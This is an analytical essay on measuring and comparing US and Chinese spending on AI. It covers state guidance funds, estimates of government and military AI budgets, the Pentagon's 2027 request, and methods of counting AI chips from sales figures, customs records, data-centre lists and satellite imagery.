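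The government issued a further framework in January 2026. According to *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (Zhu, 2026), its 14 measures cover where government funds should invest and who should manage them, and are meant to stop regions from wasting money on near-identical investments. The need for this framework a year after the State Council's rules suggests that duplication had continued.

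### The new national funds

Stanford HAI's timeline for March 2025 lists a $138 billion Chinese state venture capital fund for AI and other advanced technologies. This is the national venture capital guidance fund, whose target is 1 trillion yuan. Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026) converts the same trillion to $144 billion, and at the December 2026 exchange rate it is $149 billion. The yuan's rise makes the fund look $11 billion larger in dollars, though its target in yuan is the same.

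The central government is contributing 100 billion yuan, a tenth of the headline figure of one trillion. Three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong, have over 50 billion yuan each, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). The rest has to come from investors lower in the fund structure, mostly in sub-funds.

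The planned sub-funds don't obviously add up to a trillion yuan. National Business Daily's *一周产业基金* (2026) reports a plan for more than 600 of them, and their average size is capped at 1 billion yuan, according to 金's *从基础研究重大专项到551亿创投基金，长三角如何接力科创* (2026). Six hundred sub-funds of that size would hold 600 billion yuan. Reaching a trillion would take about 1,000 sub-funds, unless the target includes other money, such as what private investors put into the same companies.

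Far less money has been invested so far. 金 reports that by the end of October 2026, the regional fund for the Yangtze Delta, around Shanghai, had approved investments of 5.6 billion yuan out of its 55.1 billion. Most of the approvals were for sub-funds, which must still choose companies to invest in. Still, approving 10% in ten months is not slow for a fund that has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its shares.

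Two other national funds are closer to AI. The third phase of the national chip fund dates from May 2024 and has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, and a national AI industry fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion. Registered capital is what shareholders have agreed to pay in, so neither figure shows how much companies have received. To find that out, an outsider would have to trace shareholdings company by company, as Beraja and colleagues did. The chip fund also invests in the AI fund, so adding the two counts some money twice. Much of the chip fund's money will also support chips unrelated to AI.

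Even if the new funds reach their targets, they would change the yearly comparison less than their size suggests. A trillion yuan invested evenly over ten years, with 23% going to AI companies, comes to about $3.4 billion a year. The AI fund would add about $0.9 billion a year on the same schedule. Together they would lower the 2025 ratio from 23 to 1 to about 17 to 1, assuming the private figures don't already include any of their deals.

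## Government AI budgets and the line between civil and military

Guidance funds buy shares in companies, but governments also pay for AI directly, through research grants, equipment purchases and defence programmes. Few government budgets have a line for AI. To estimate the spending, analysts look for lines that probably contain some AI and multiply each by an estimate of the AI share:

AI spending = budget line × share of the line that goes to AI

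The budget line usually comes from an official document. Most of the error comes from the share.

### China's research budget in 2018

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) of CSET used this method to estimate what China's central and local governments spent on AI research in 2018. They started from the Ministry of Finance's total for science and technology, 832.7 billion yuan, and kept the three lines that match the usual definition of R&D: basic research (64.9 billion), applied research (175.7 billion) and experimental development (196 billion), the work of turning research into new products and processes.

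Acharya and Arnold estimated the AI share of each kind of research from a programme with better records. For basic research, they used the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such research. Grants whose descriptions included terms such as "machine learning" accounted for 3.1% of the money. In the foundation's own statistics for its main grant programme, AI accounted for 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included. They settled on a range of 1–3%.

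Acharya and Arnold based their estimate for applied research and development on the National Key R&D Programs, in which the government invites bids for specific projects. They reviewed 40 calls for bids, which described 594 projects. Under a strict standard, they counted only the 22 projects that mentioned AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks. Under a looser standard, they also counted robots and "smart" systems, which raised the total to 85. The calls gave no budgets for individual projects, so they divided each programme's money equally among its projects. AI's share of the money came to 3% under the strict standard and 13% under the looser one. They lowered the higher figure to 10%, partly because many of the robotics and "smart" projects would involve heavy spending on hardware.

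The defence estimate required much more guesswork, because China does not publish a military research budget. The ministry's detailed lines add up to only 523.9 billion yuan, which leaves 308.8 billion unexplained. Acharya and Arnold treated all of the unexplained money as military, although they considered that highly unlikely. They assumed that 60% of it went to R&D, a share from an earlier analysis of 2011 spending, and that 1–10% of the R&D was for AI, roughly the same share as in the civil programmes.

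| Government R&D in China, 2018 | Budget | Assumed AI share | AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 billion yuan | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 billion yuan | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| All civil research | 436.7 billion yuan | | $1.7–5.7 billion |
| Defence | up to 185 billion yuan | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| Total | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

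The $0.3 billion for defence combines the lowest AI share with the highest possible military budget, so it is not a true minimum. If only half of the unexplained money was military, the low end would be about $0.13 billion.

Acharya and Arnold had low to moderate confidence in their estimate for basic research, low confidence in the one for applied research, and very low confidence in those for defence and the total. They asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude of these estimates. But they had moderate to high confidence that China was not spending the tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research that people had inferred from a widely quoted claim of $70 billion by 2020.

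We can reasonably be much surer of the conclusion than of the numbers behind it. To reach $20 billion, AI spending would have had to make up about 22% of all government R&D, even if the unexplained money is counted as military. Nothing in the programmes examined came close to that share. Changing the exchange rate doesn't support the higher claims either. At 4 yuan to the dollar, roughly the 2020 PPP rate, the upper end of the total would be about $14 billion.

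### A stricter definition of AI

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, examined how much of China's spending on civil AI research could be fairly compared with US federal spending. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) put the amount at only $138 million for 2018.

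Most of the difference comes from scope and definition. Colvin and colleagues didn't try to estimate a national total, and they used the US government's method of classifying computing research, which puts each project into one of 11 categories according to its main purpose. A project to build a robot that uses machine vision, for example, counts as robotics and adds nothing to the AI spending figure.

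When Colvin and colleagues searched the National Key R&D Programs for AI keywords, they found 61 projects, but only 11 were mainly about AI. Those 11 received 0.7% of the programmes' money, compared with the 3–13% that Acharya and Arnold had found for AI. For the natural science foundation, Colvin and colleagues classified grants by research field and put AI's share at about 1%. That is close to the foundation's own figure, but only a third of the 3.1% that the earlier keyword search had found. In both cases, keyword searches gave a much larger AI share than a stricter classification did.

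The strict definition also lowers the American figure. The US government's civil budget request for 2020 included $654 million in the AI category and another $319 million for AI work in other categories. A comparison that used only the AI category would therefore miss about a third of American civil AI research.

Even the $138 million may be too high for a single year, because the largest part, $82 million, comes from one national AI project whose budget seems to cover several years. Such projects usually last three to five years, so the annual amount would be $16–27 million, and the total would fall to roughly $70–85 million.

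Only the science foundation and the National Key R&D Programs published enough data to analyse in full, and together they accounted for about 10% of the $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civil R&D. Both were also known to fund AI, so AI may take a larger share of their spending than of the other 90%. Colvin and colleagues concluded that no credible national estimate was possible.

Applying their AI shares to the ministry's budget lines anyway gives about $0.5 billion for all civil research, less than a third of CSET's low estimate. The published range of $1.7–5.7 billion is therefore too narrow, because it leaves out a reasonable definition of AI. Including that definition would widen the range to $0.5–5.7 billion. Since only the lower end changes, spending of tens of billions in 2018 becomes even less likely.

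### Estimates since then

Later research, which draws on other records, suggests that the early estimates of guidance funds' AI investment were too low. Acharya and Arnold excluded these funds from their total because companies can spend the money on anything, but estimated separately that the funds invested at most $2–8 billion in AI in 2018. Colvin and colleagues set a ceiling of about $6 billion, the total venture capital that Chinese AI companies reportedly received that year.

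Beraja and colleagues later traced $184 billion of guidance-fund money to AI companies. If that investment rose by the same amount each year from 2015 to 2023, it would have been about $16 billion in 2018, far above the supposed ceiling. Their broader definition of AI probably explains part of the gap. The rest may be state money that the venture capital databases missed.

The 2018 estimates are also a poor guide to current research spending, because China's total R&D spending has about doubled since then. If government spending on AI research has grown at the same rate, the CSET range would now be about $4–17 billion at the December 2026 exchange rate. If AI's share of the research budget has also doubled, the range would be $8–34 billion. Spending of tens of billions is therefore possible today, although the evidence made it very unlikely for 2018.

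### What American and European contract totals leave out

Analysts can avoid guessing what share of a budget goes to AI by adding up individual contracts and grants that mention AI. Stanford HAI did this for the United States and Europe, and found $20.4 billion of American public spending over 2013–2024 compared with $3.7 billion in Europe. The two totals cover different kinds of spending, so the ratio of more than 5 to 1 is not a like-for-like comparison.

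| Public AI spending, 2013–2024 | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | $15.9 billion | not included |
| Contracts | $3.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Other agreements, often for prototypes | $0.65 billion | not included |

More than three-quarters of the American total is grants, mostly for research. Stanford HAI left out European grants because there is no systematic data on them. The European figure therefore omits most of what Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, spends on AI. The United States and Europe spend almost the same amount on AI contracts.

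Even that comparison is uneven, because the American figures record money that agencies have legally committed, whereas many European contracts are framework agreements, which set a maximum that a public body may spend over several years. If European governments end up spending a hypothetical 60% of those maximums, the American lead in contracts would be about 1.8 to 1. The European data also exclude Northern Ireland.

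The US Department of Defense accounts for 73% of American spending on AI contracts and other agreements, so civil agencies spent about $1.2 billion this way in 12 years. That is a third of the European total, for which Stanford HAI does not list defence as a separate category. Europe may therefore be ahead in civil AI contracts and far behind in military ones, but it is impossible to compare civil spending as a whole because grants are missing from the data.

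The contract data probably miss most American military AI as well. The Defense Department's share comes to about $3.4 billion over the 12 years, but the department planned to spend $4 billion on AI research in 2020 alone, according to a Bloomberg Government analysis that Acharya and Arnold cite. A contract for an aircraft or a logistics system may include AI without mentioning it.

### How much of a drone is AI?

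Suppose a military spends $1 billion on a drone programme, including $50 million for the software that lets the drones fly and find targets by themselves. How much of the $1 billion counts as AI spending depends on the accounting rule.

| Rule | AI spending |
|---|---|
| Count the full cost of any system that uses AI | $1 billion |
| Count only the AI software | $50 million |
| Classify each programme by its main purpose, with robotics separate from AI | $0 |

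If two countries run identical drone programmes, and an analyst counts the full cost of one but only the software cost of the other, the first will seem to spend 20 times as much on AI. Under the main-purpose rule, neither would appear to spend anything. An analyst can also miss the software by accident when the manufacturer charges one price for the whole drone and the contract doesn't mention AI.

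None of these rules is always right. The full cost is useful for judging how many autonomous weapons a country is buying, and the software cost for judging how much AI development it is paying for. A figure in between can also be reasonable, because the drones may need special cameras and onboard chips that ordinary drones lack. If those cost $150 million on top of the software, the extra cost of making the drones autonomous is $200 million. But governments rarely publish the cost breakdown needed to work that out.

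The counting rule also affects spending trends. A military might pay for drone software in the first two years and spend the next five buying the drones. If only software counted, its AI spending would fall to zero just as the drones entered service. If full systems counted, spending would rise sharply in the third year. Logistics raises the same problem, since a $200 million supply system could include a $2 million program that predicts when trucks will break down.

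### What 18,000 Chinese contracts can show

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the companies that supply them publish many notices of what they want to buy and who won the contract. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, another CSET study, collected 66,207 notices from April to November 2020. These included 18,354 public contract awards for equipment. The study turned them into an annual estimate in four steps:

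1. The researchers searched contract names for 14 keywords, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches.
2. They removed 180 contracts that had little to do with AI, such as those for automated factory machinery. The remaining 343 made up 1.9% of the public contracts.
3. They estimated the PLA's annual equipment spending at $86 billion. This was 41% of the official 2021 defence budget, a share that dates from 2017.
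4. They took 1.9% of $86 billion, which is about $1.6 billion.

The final estimate is roughly 13 times the annual amount implied by the contract records. The 205 AI contracts with a published price averaged $240,000. At that average, all 343 would total $82 million, or about $120 million over a full year.

This extrapolation has a weakness, because 1.9% is AI's share of contracts, not of their value. Each contract in the dataset counts equally, whether it is for toilet seats, ball bearings or combat drones. If AI contracts are worth half as much as the average contract, the estimate should be $0.8 billion.

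The result also depends on which buyers are counted. State-owned arms companies, research institutes and regional commands awarded most of the contracts. The PLA's own service branches awarded 3,726, and about one in 20 of those involved AI. Applying that share to the equipment budget gives $4.3 billion.

Fedasiuk and colleagues describe $1.6 billion as a floor because secret projects and research would add to it. That is plausible, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that the true total is at least that high.

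About a quarter of the notices, and one in eight of the contract awards, were confidential or secret. The largest public AI contract was worth only $3 million, which is tiny for a weapons programme, and Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most expensive projects are probably classified. Scaling up from public contracts assumes that secret purchases have the same AI share as public ones. If half the equipment budget were secret and 5% of that half went to AI, total AI spending would be about $3 billion instead of $1.6 billion.

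Fedasiuk and colleagues combined their $1.6 billion with the earlier ceiling of $2.7 billion for Chinese defence AI research, and concluded that China's military probably spent about as much on AI as the US military. But the $1.6 billion is for equipment and the $2.7 billion is for research, so they are not ends of one range. Adding the equipment estimate to the full research range would give $1.9–4.3 billion.

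Analyses cited for the United States put military AI spending at $0.8–1.3 billion in 2020, with another $1.7–3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Such systems make up 35% of the 343 Chinese contracts, so the fairer American figure is the sum, $2.5–4.8 billion. This range overlaps a lot with the Chinese one, and either country could have spent more. Using a military PPP would raise the Chinese range further.

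CSET has continued this work with newer contracts. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the purchasing requests cover drone swarms, tools for making deepfakes and systems that make decisions autonomously. Requests like these are good evidence of what the PLA wants but weak evidence of what it spends, because a request may never lead to a purchase.

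### The American defence request for 2027

American military budgets are much more open, but the figures for AI still vary widely. The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that this includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the systems that connect commanders, sensors and weapons across the armed forces. Some of that money may pay for networks that have little to do with AI.

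A separate request covers drones. The Pentagon wants $54.6 billion in 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and tests them, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in 2026. The request counts full systems. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that $53.6 billion of it covers "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and maintenance. Part of the increase comes from grouping existing kinds of work under one office, so it overstates the growth in American spending on drones.

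Some of the $53.6 billion is probably for defences against drones. MeriTalk gives the same total for an initiative called Drone Dominance, with $39.2 billion for autonomous systems. It also reports $20.6 billion for defences against drones, of which $14.4 billion belongs to the initiative. The $39.2 billion and the $14.4 billion add up to exactly $53.6 billion, so an analyst who added the full $20.6 billion to the $53.6 billion would count $14.4 billion twice.

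| American military AI figure | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and other agreements that mention AI, 2024 | about $0.6 billion | Legally committed |
| Autonomous Warfare Group, 2026 | $0.23 billion | Received |
| Autonomous Warfare Group, 2027, regular budget only | $1 billion | Requested |
| Autonomous Warfare Group, 2027, in full | $54.6 billion | Requested |
| AI and joint command and control, 2027 | $58.5 billion | Requested |

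Most of the $55 billion requested for the Pentagon's drone plan may never arrive. Only $1 billion of it is in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other 98% depends on reconciliation, a special procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. In late November, Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Beinart (2026), in *Coons*. Some of the money could still come through regular funding, because a Senate Appropriations Committee bill would move nearly $69 billion of the Pentagon's $350 billion in one-time requests there.

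The size of the largest AI item is also uncertain. MeriTalk reports $46 billion for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal*, based on later budget documents, gives $29.5 billion for 2027. The $46 billion may cover more years or more accounts.

Either way, most of the spending on the arsenal is for compute. The budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop describe secure data centres, AI chips and supercomputers, so this budget resembles Amazon's or Microsoft's capital investment more than spending on drone software. Even $46 billion would be only about 6% of what the four largest American cloud spenders expect to invest in 2026.

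The 37-to-1 ratio between the $58.5 billion American request and the $1.6 billion estimate for China is meaningless, because it compares a request for 2027, much of it for data centres, with an estimate of equipment purchases based on contracts from 2020. China may have military data centres and drone programmes on a similar scale, and neither its published budget nor the public contracts would show them.

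### Civilian technology in military hands

All these methods rely on analysts being able to tell civil AI from military AI. China's policy of military–civil fusion deliberately makes this harder by encouraging civilian companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, people and money. Of the 273 suppliers that CSET identified in the 2020 contracts, most were private technology companies founded after 2010, and many had received equipment, staff, information or capital from the state, directly or indirectly.

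A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, similarly found that nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers it covered reported no state ownership. That figure relies on company disclosures, and a supplier might not disclose that a guidance fund is an indirect shareholder. The study also found that long-established defence organisations were still among the top suppliers, so the PLA hasn't simply switched to start-ups.

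Military budgets can greatly understate the AI an army gets from such companies. Suppose a firm spends $20 million developing image recognition for shops and then sells a version to the PLA for $240,000. The $20 million counts as private investment or company spending, and only the $240,000 counts as military spending. An army that developed the same software itself would record $20 million of military AI spending.

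Public research money can also be misclassified. The top suppliers in the later CSET study include the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry. A civil research grant to one of them counts as civil R&D, even if the results are used in a missile. The estimate for 2018 could therefore have included some military research in its civil total, while its defence total may have included civil spending that the ministry hadn't itemised.

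The United States has no policy as sweeping as military–civil fusion, but its armed forces also depend on civilian AI. FedScoop describes the Pentagon as hurrying to integrate commercial models into battle management and threat analysis. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model, the military pays $10 million a year to use it, and military users account for 2% of all use. Military AI spending could reasonably be counted as $10 million, the price of access, or as $20 million, the military's share of the training cost. But another country would have to spend closer to $1 billion to build a similar model.

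Adding civil and military spending together avoids the need to separate them, but it counts a military payment to a laboratory twice if the total also includes the laboratory's own spending. For China, nobody outside the government can calculate a complete total even then, because they can't see what the classified contracts bought.

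## Counting chips from sales, customs records and data centres

Chips leave more evidence than budgets do. A few companies design nearly all AI chips, most of the chips cross at least one border, and a large data centre needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Analysts have used each of these facts to count chips, and others have listed the data centres that companies announce. Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 15%, depending on the method.

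| Method | Starting point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Chipmakers' revenue | over 70% for five companies alone | just over 5% |
| Customs | Trade records and domestic production | 72% | about 10% |
| Lists of data centres | Public announcements | 75% of the listed total | 15% of the listed total |

Satellite images measure one site at a time, so they don't give a national share.

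### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely how many chips it sold. You and colleagues estimate the number in four steps:

1. They take Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products, which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.
2. They divide it among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors. The H100 and its successor, the H200, brought in about 80% of it in 2023 and 2024.
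3. They divide each model's revenue by an estimated price. At $25,000 a chip, for example, $10 billion of revenue means 400,000 chips.
4. They convert the chips to H100e.

The other designers publish less. Google buys its own chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom, so the TPU estimate starts from Broadcom's revenue. The Amazon estimate starts from two data-centre campuses that hold about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips. You and colleagues assume these are roughly half of all Trainium2 chips, which gives a total of 2.5 million. They have no revenue figure for Huawei, so they combine other analysts' estimates.

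Prices are a large source of error because big customers negotiate discounts that they don't publish. In late 2025, Jensen Huang gave outsiders a rare chance to check the method when he said Nvidia had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. You et al. had attributed about $126 billion in sales to these chips, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. They think 4.2 million is more likely, because Huang is unlikely to have rounded 5 million down to 4 million. The count was therefore uncertain by about a fifth, even for the best-documented AI chips in the world.

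Most of the published 90% intervals are wider than that. The upper bound is typically twice the lower, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in its Amazon ones. Its *AI chip components documentation* explains that it can also check the totals against the supply of parts. If the estimated sales needed more memory than the world's factories could make, the estimate must be too high.

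### From chips to owners

The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among companies, then checks the result against their capital spending. It raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025 from about 11% to about 13%, because the lower figure would have meant that Nvidia chips took up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI boom.

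Nvidia also breaks down its revenue by country, but these figures are an unreliable guide to national totals because for years they were based on where customers received the bill. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to Singapore but shipped less than 2% there, so a ranking by billing address would greatly overstate Singapore's share. Much of Nvidia's hardware also goes first to server makers, often Taiwanese, which then deliver it to the final customer.

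For China, Epoch AI avoids the problem by using the type of chip instead of billing records. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to comply with American export controls, and nearly all of them went to Chinese customers. Epoch AI counts these chips towards China's total, adds the earlier standard-chip sales that Nvidia has disclosed, and assigns every Huawei chip to China.

This is how Epoch AI arrives at just over 5% for Chinese companies, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI also estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100e, or roughly 25% of the world's total. That implies about 20 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, and about 1 million for China. You et al. credit Huawei with 710,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025, and Emberson's data show about 300,000 H100e of Nvidia's China-only chips through 2024, which together come to nearly the same amount for China.

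The 90% interval for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, a range of 1.4 million, which is more than China's total. This uncertainty hardly affects the ranking, because China would be far behind at either end, but it does affect the exact ratio.

The intervals for two companies can also overlap even when it is clear which company has more chips. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, the totals for Microsoft and Meta both rise. Epoch AI therefore warns that an overlap does not necessarily mean either company could be ahead.

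Counting sales overstates how much compute is running, because chips take time to install. With the world's stock growing 3.3-fold a year, a four-month delay between sale and operation would mean that about a third of all the compute sold so far is not yet running. The overstatement is larger for countries whose stocks are growing faster. China's share of the total has been falling, so the sales method probably overstates the American lead slightly.

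The product-based method for China will also work less well in future. Several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s in recent months, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Nvidia sells the H200 around the world, and Epoch AI's sales data combine it with the H100, so you can no longer tell from the chip model which country the buyer is from.

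### Customs records

Customs records follow the goods instead of the bill. In principle, the arithmetic is simple:

chips that stay in a country = imports + domestic production − exports

Epoch AI got its figures of 72% and 10% by combining customs records with data on domestic production. AI chip imports and exports are hard to measure because customs officers record goods under broad product codes.

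The customs code that covers most AI chips, HS 854231, also covers the processors in laptops, cars and washing machines. According to *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, a summary by the trade data site OEC, world imports under this code fell from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products more than tripled over about the same period, from $11.3 billion to $38.9 billion. An analyst who used the code to track AI chips would have reported a decline while sales of those chips were growing rapidly.

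Many AI chips also cross borders inside other products. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most AI servers, often with eight AI chips that cost around $50,000 each. Customs officers record such a server as a computer, although it contains about $400,000 worth of chips. Like the customs code for chips, the code for computers also covers other goods. World Trade Atlas (2026) attributes 40.5% of world trade in data-processing machines to China, but that category includes ordinary computers and parts. According to the same site, its trade database has no separate entry for Taiwan, which appears under "Other Asia".

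*How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds. Recorded chip imports and domestic production together account for only half of that. The rest presumably arrives inside servers, phones and other finished goods, so a count that used only the customs code for chips would miss it and greatly understate US chip use.

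Adding servers to the count solves that problem but makes double counting more likely. If 10,000 chips go from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and then on to Texas, Mexico records 10,000 chips coming in and the United States records servers that contain the same 10,000. Adding up both countries' imports gives 20,000 chips. Subtracting Mexico's exports corrects the total only if the analyst knows how many chips are in the servers.

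Hong Kong complicates China's figures in a similar way, because UN trade data treat it as a separate customs territory. A chip that goes from Taiwan to Hong Kong and on to Shenzhen appears as an export twice. Chips may also be held in Hong Kong. According to Crawford, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting there while Beijing decided whether to let them in. That is about 600,000 H100e, more than half of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Depending on the method, these chips could count as sales to China, count as imports into Hong Kong, or be left out because nobody is using them.

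Two countries can record the same trade differently. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. An analyst who relied on the Malaysian records would count most of these servers as still in Malaysia.

The customs estimate for China is only about twice the ownership estimate, which is reassuring given all these problems. Smuggled chips, which can show up in Chinese import records, may explain part of the difference. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would raise the ownership figure from about 5% to about 8%. The customs figure may also include chips from smaller Chinese designers.

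### Lists of data centres

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* instead adds up individual systems, using company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and other public sources to find the number and type of chips in each. It covers about 500 AI supercomputers that started up between 2019 and early 2025. A system was included only if, when it started up, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new cluster of 1,500 similar chips would have been too small to count.

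The list covers an estimated 10–20% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers. Its shares are 75% for the United States and 15% for China, a ratio of 5 to 1, but one passage in the paper puts the American total at almost 9 times China's. That passage must be based on a different selection of systems or a different measure, or it is a mistake.

The choice of systems can change the ratio that much. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* uses a later version of the dataset, with 786 clusters. Only 482 of them have both a confirmed location and performance data. Among those, the United States has 77.6% and China 10.8%, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

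A small sample can still give accurate national shares. Pollsters estimate a country's opinions from a thousand people, because they choose those people more or less at random. Data centres get onto this list because someone publicised them, which is far from random. What matters is whether the list covers the same proportion of each country's compute:

true ratio = ratio in the list × (coverage of China ÷ coverage of the United States)

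| Coverage of US compute | Coverage of Chinese compute | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 to 1 |

All three rows fit the estimate that the list covers 10–20% of the total, so that estimate alone can't rule out an American lead of either 2.5 to 1 or 10 to 1.

The researchers found few of Google's TPUs, because Google mostly uses them internally and hardly publicises them. Since Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, this could make the American share too low. Chinese owners may also have become more secretive, which could make China's share too low, although the researchers concluded that this had not affected their coverage. They consider the national shares broadly representative. The customs figures suggest that the list somewhat overstates China's share, but the two cover different years, and China's share has been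 falling.

I would trust the list more on the largest systems than on national totals, because it includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

Some readers have dropped the caveats. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, states that the United States "controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute". The figure is the share of compute on a partial list that is located in the United States, so it doesn't establish the country's share of the world total or how much compute it controls.

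### Satellite images

Satellite images can show a data centre that its owner never announced. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof shows roughly how much power the computers below can use.

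Cottier and Bye first had to decide which buildings held AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably hold ordinary servers. Four buildings elsewhere have dense cooling. Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate that these four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers.

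They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and another shows coloured blurs where fans were turning. They concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

To estimate the number of chips from power, they assumed that Huawei filled each building with the models it was selling four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. If the four buildings have similar capacities, that is about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for the rest of the server. Together, the chips equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

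Horinger has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. If we hold the Colossus 2 figure fixed, the interval for Horinger gives a range of about 3% to 12%.

Cooling equipment shows how much hardware a building could run, which may be more than it actually runs. If the racks were only half full, the estimate would be double the true figure, and the images might look the same. The estimate of the chip mix is also uncertain, because satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are 910Cs or 910Bs.

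The methods also depend on each other. The Horinger estimate of which chips are in the buildings is based partly on Epoch AI's sales data, while the sales estimate of how many chips Amazon has is based partly on satellite data. Agreement between two such estimates is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. Cottier and Bye do check that Horinger's chips fit within known sales. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and the site would have used 11% of them, which is plausible for a flagship campus.

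The 14 to 1 ratio compares two sites and can't be applied to whole countries, because a country could have a great deal of compute spread over many medium-sized data centres. Still, Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100e by this estimate, roughly as much as all Chinese companies together owned at the end of 2025.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei's production matters for both the sales and the customs estimates because it is the largest part of China's domestic supply, but it is also one of the least certain inputs. For 2025, You and colleagues compared figures from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the investment research firm Bernstein and the US Commerce Department. The table converts each figure to H100e using the team's average ratings for the two chips.

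| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | about 70,000–150,000 |
| You and colleagues | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | 530,000 |

You et al. give a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, which excludes two of the three estimates they considered. They favour SemiAnalysis because its work is much more detailed, which is a fair reason to put the central estimate near its figure but doesn't justify near certainty that Bernstein is wrong. The notes in Emberson's data describe the intervals for Huawei's unit numbers as "relatively unprincipled" and advise against taking them too literally. If Bernstein were right, Chinese companies' share of the world's compute would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, from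 just over 5% to about 4.5%.

The Commerce Department's figure may be low because the department counted only chips made entirely within China, a possibility raised by You et al. Until the United States tightened its export controls, Huawei relied on imports for two main parts: high-bandwidth memory and logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, which came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A Huawei chip with a Taiwanese die is still part of China's compute, but it is poor evidence of what Chinese factories could produce once the imported dies run out.

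In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's new Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. With four times as many chips, each seven times as powerful, Nvidia would produce 28 times as much compute. Somala and Bye put the gap at roughly 25 times, so Huawei would produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia. The share is slightly lower in Epoch AI's summary of the full study.

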